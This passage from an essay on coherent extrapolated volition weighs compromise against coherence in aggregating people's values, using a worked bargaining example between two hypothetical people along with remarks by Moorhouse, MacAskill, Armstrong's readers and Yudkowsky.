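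Threats could undo this. If Elena credibly threatened to fill her distant resources with suffering, at −1 per unit to Tom, he would face a total of 100 − 810 = −710. He would give up everything he owned to prevent it. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that extortion could cancel the gains from trade or make matters worse than if nobody had bargained. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse agrees with a reader that the essays don't discuss negative futures. He says this was to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely.

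One of Armstrong's readers thought compromise was the obvious way for CEV to succeed, since people have become more cooperative over history. Another replied that CEV is an algorithm and doesn't simply continue historical trends. People cooperate partly because they need one another's work and fear one another's resistance, and a very capable AI might remove both reasons.

A compromise also differs from coherence. After their trade, Elena still cares little about distant lives, and Tom still cares about them as much as about near ones. Each supports the deal because it is better than no deal. The AI can find coherence just by working out what people would want, but to find a fair bargain it also needs information that their values alone don't determine, namely what each person starts with and what happens if they fail to agree.

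Yudkowsky's later account still allows some compromise. In an example on Arbital, two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a juice they both like or, failing that, one that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, using a coin toss or something similar to decide who wins. A coin toss is a sensible way to choose a drink, but few people would accept one to decide whether abortion should be legal.

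In 2004 he wanted people to compromise when they wrote ordinary rules, but not when they decided how to make rules, because otherwise they might have to compromise even on whether to keep compromising.

People might cohere on a method of bargaining even if they disagreed about everything they were bargaining over. Elena and Tom could both prefer peaceful trade to threats, but they would probably disagree about the starting point. If Elena keeps her 90%, she can refuse any deal worth less than 98.1 to her. If they start with equal shares, her holdings are worth only 54.5 to her, and Tom could keep up to 45 of the nearby units and still offer her a deal worth accepting.
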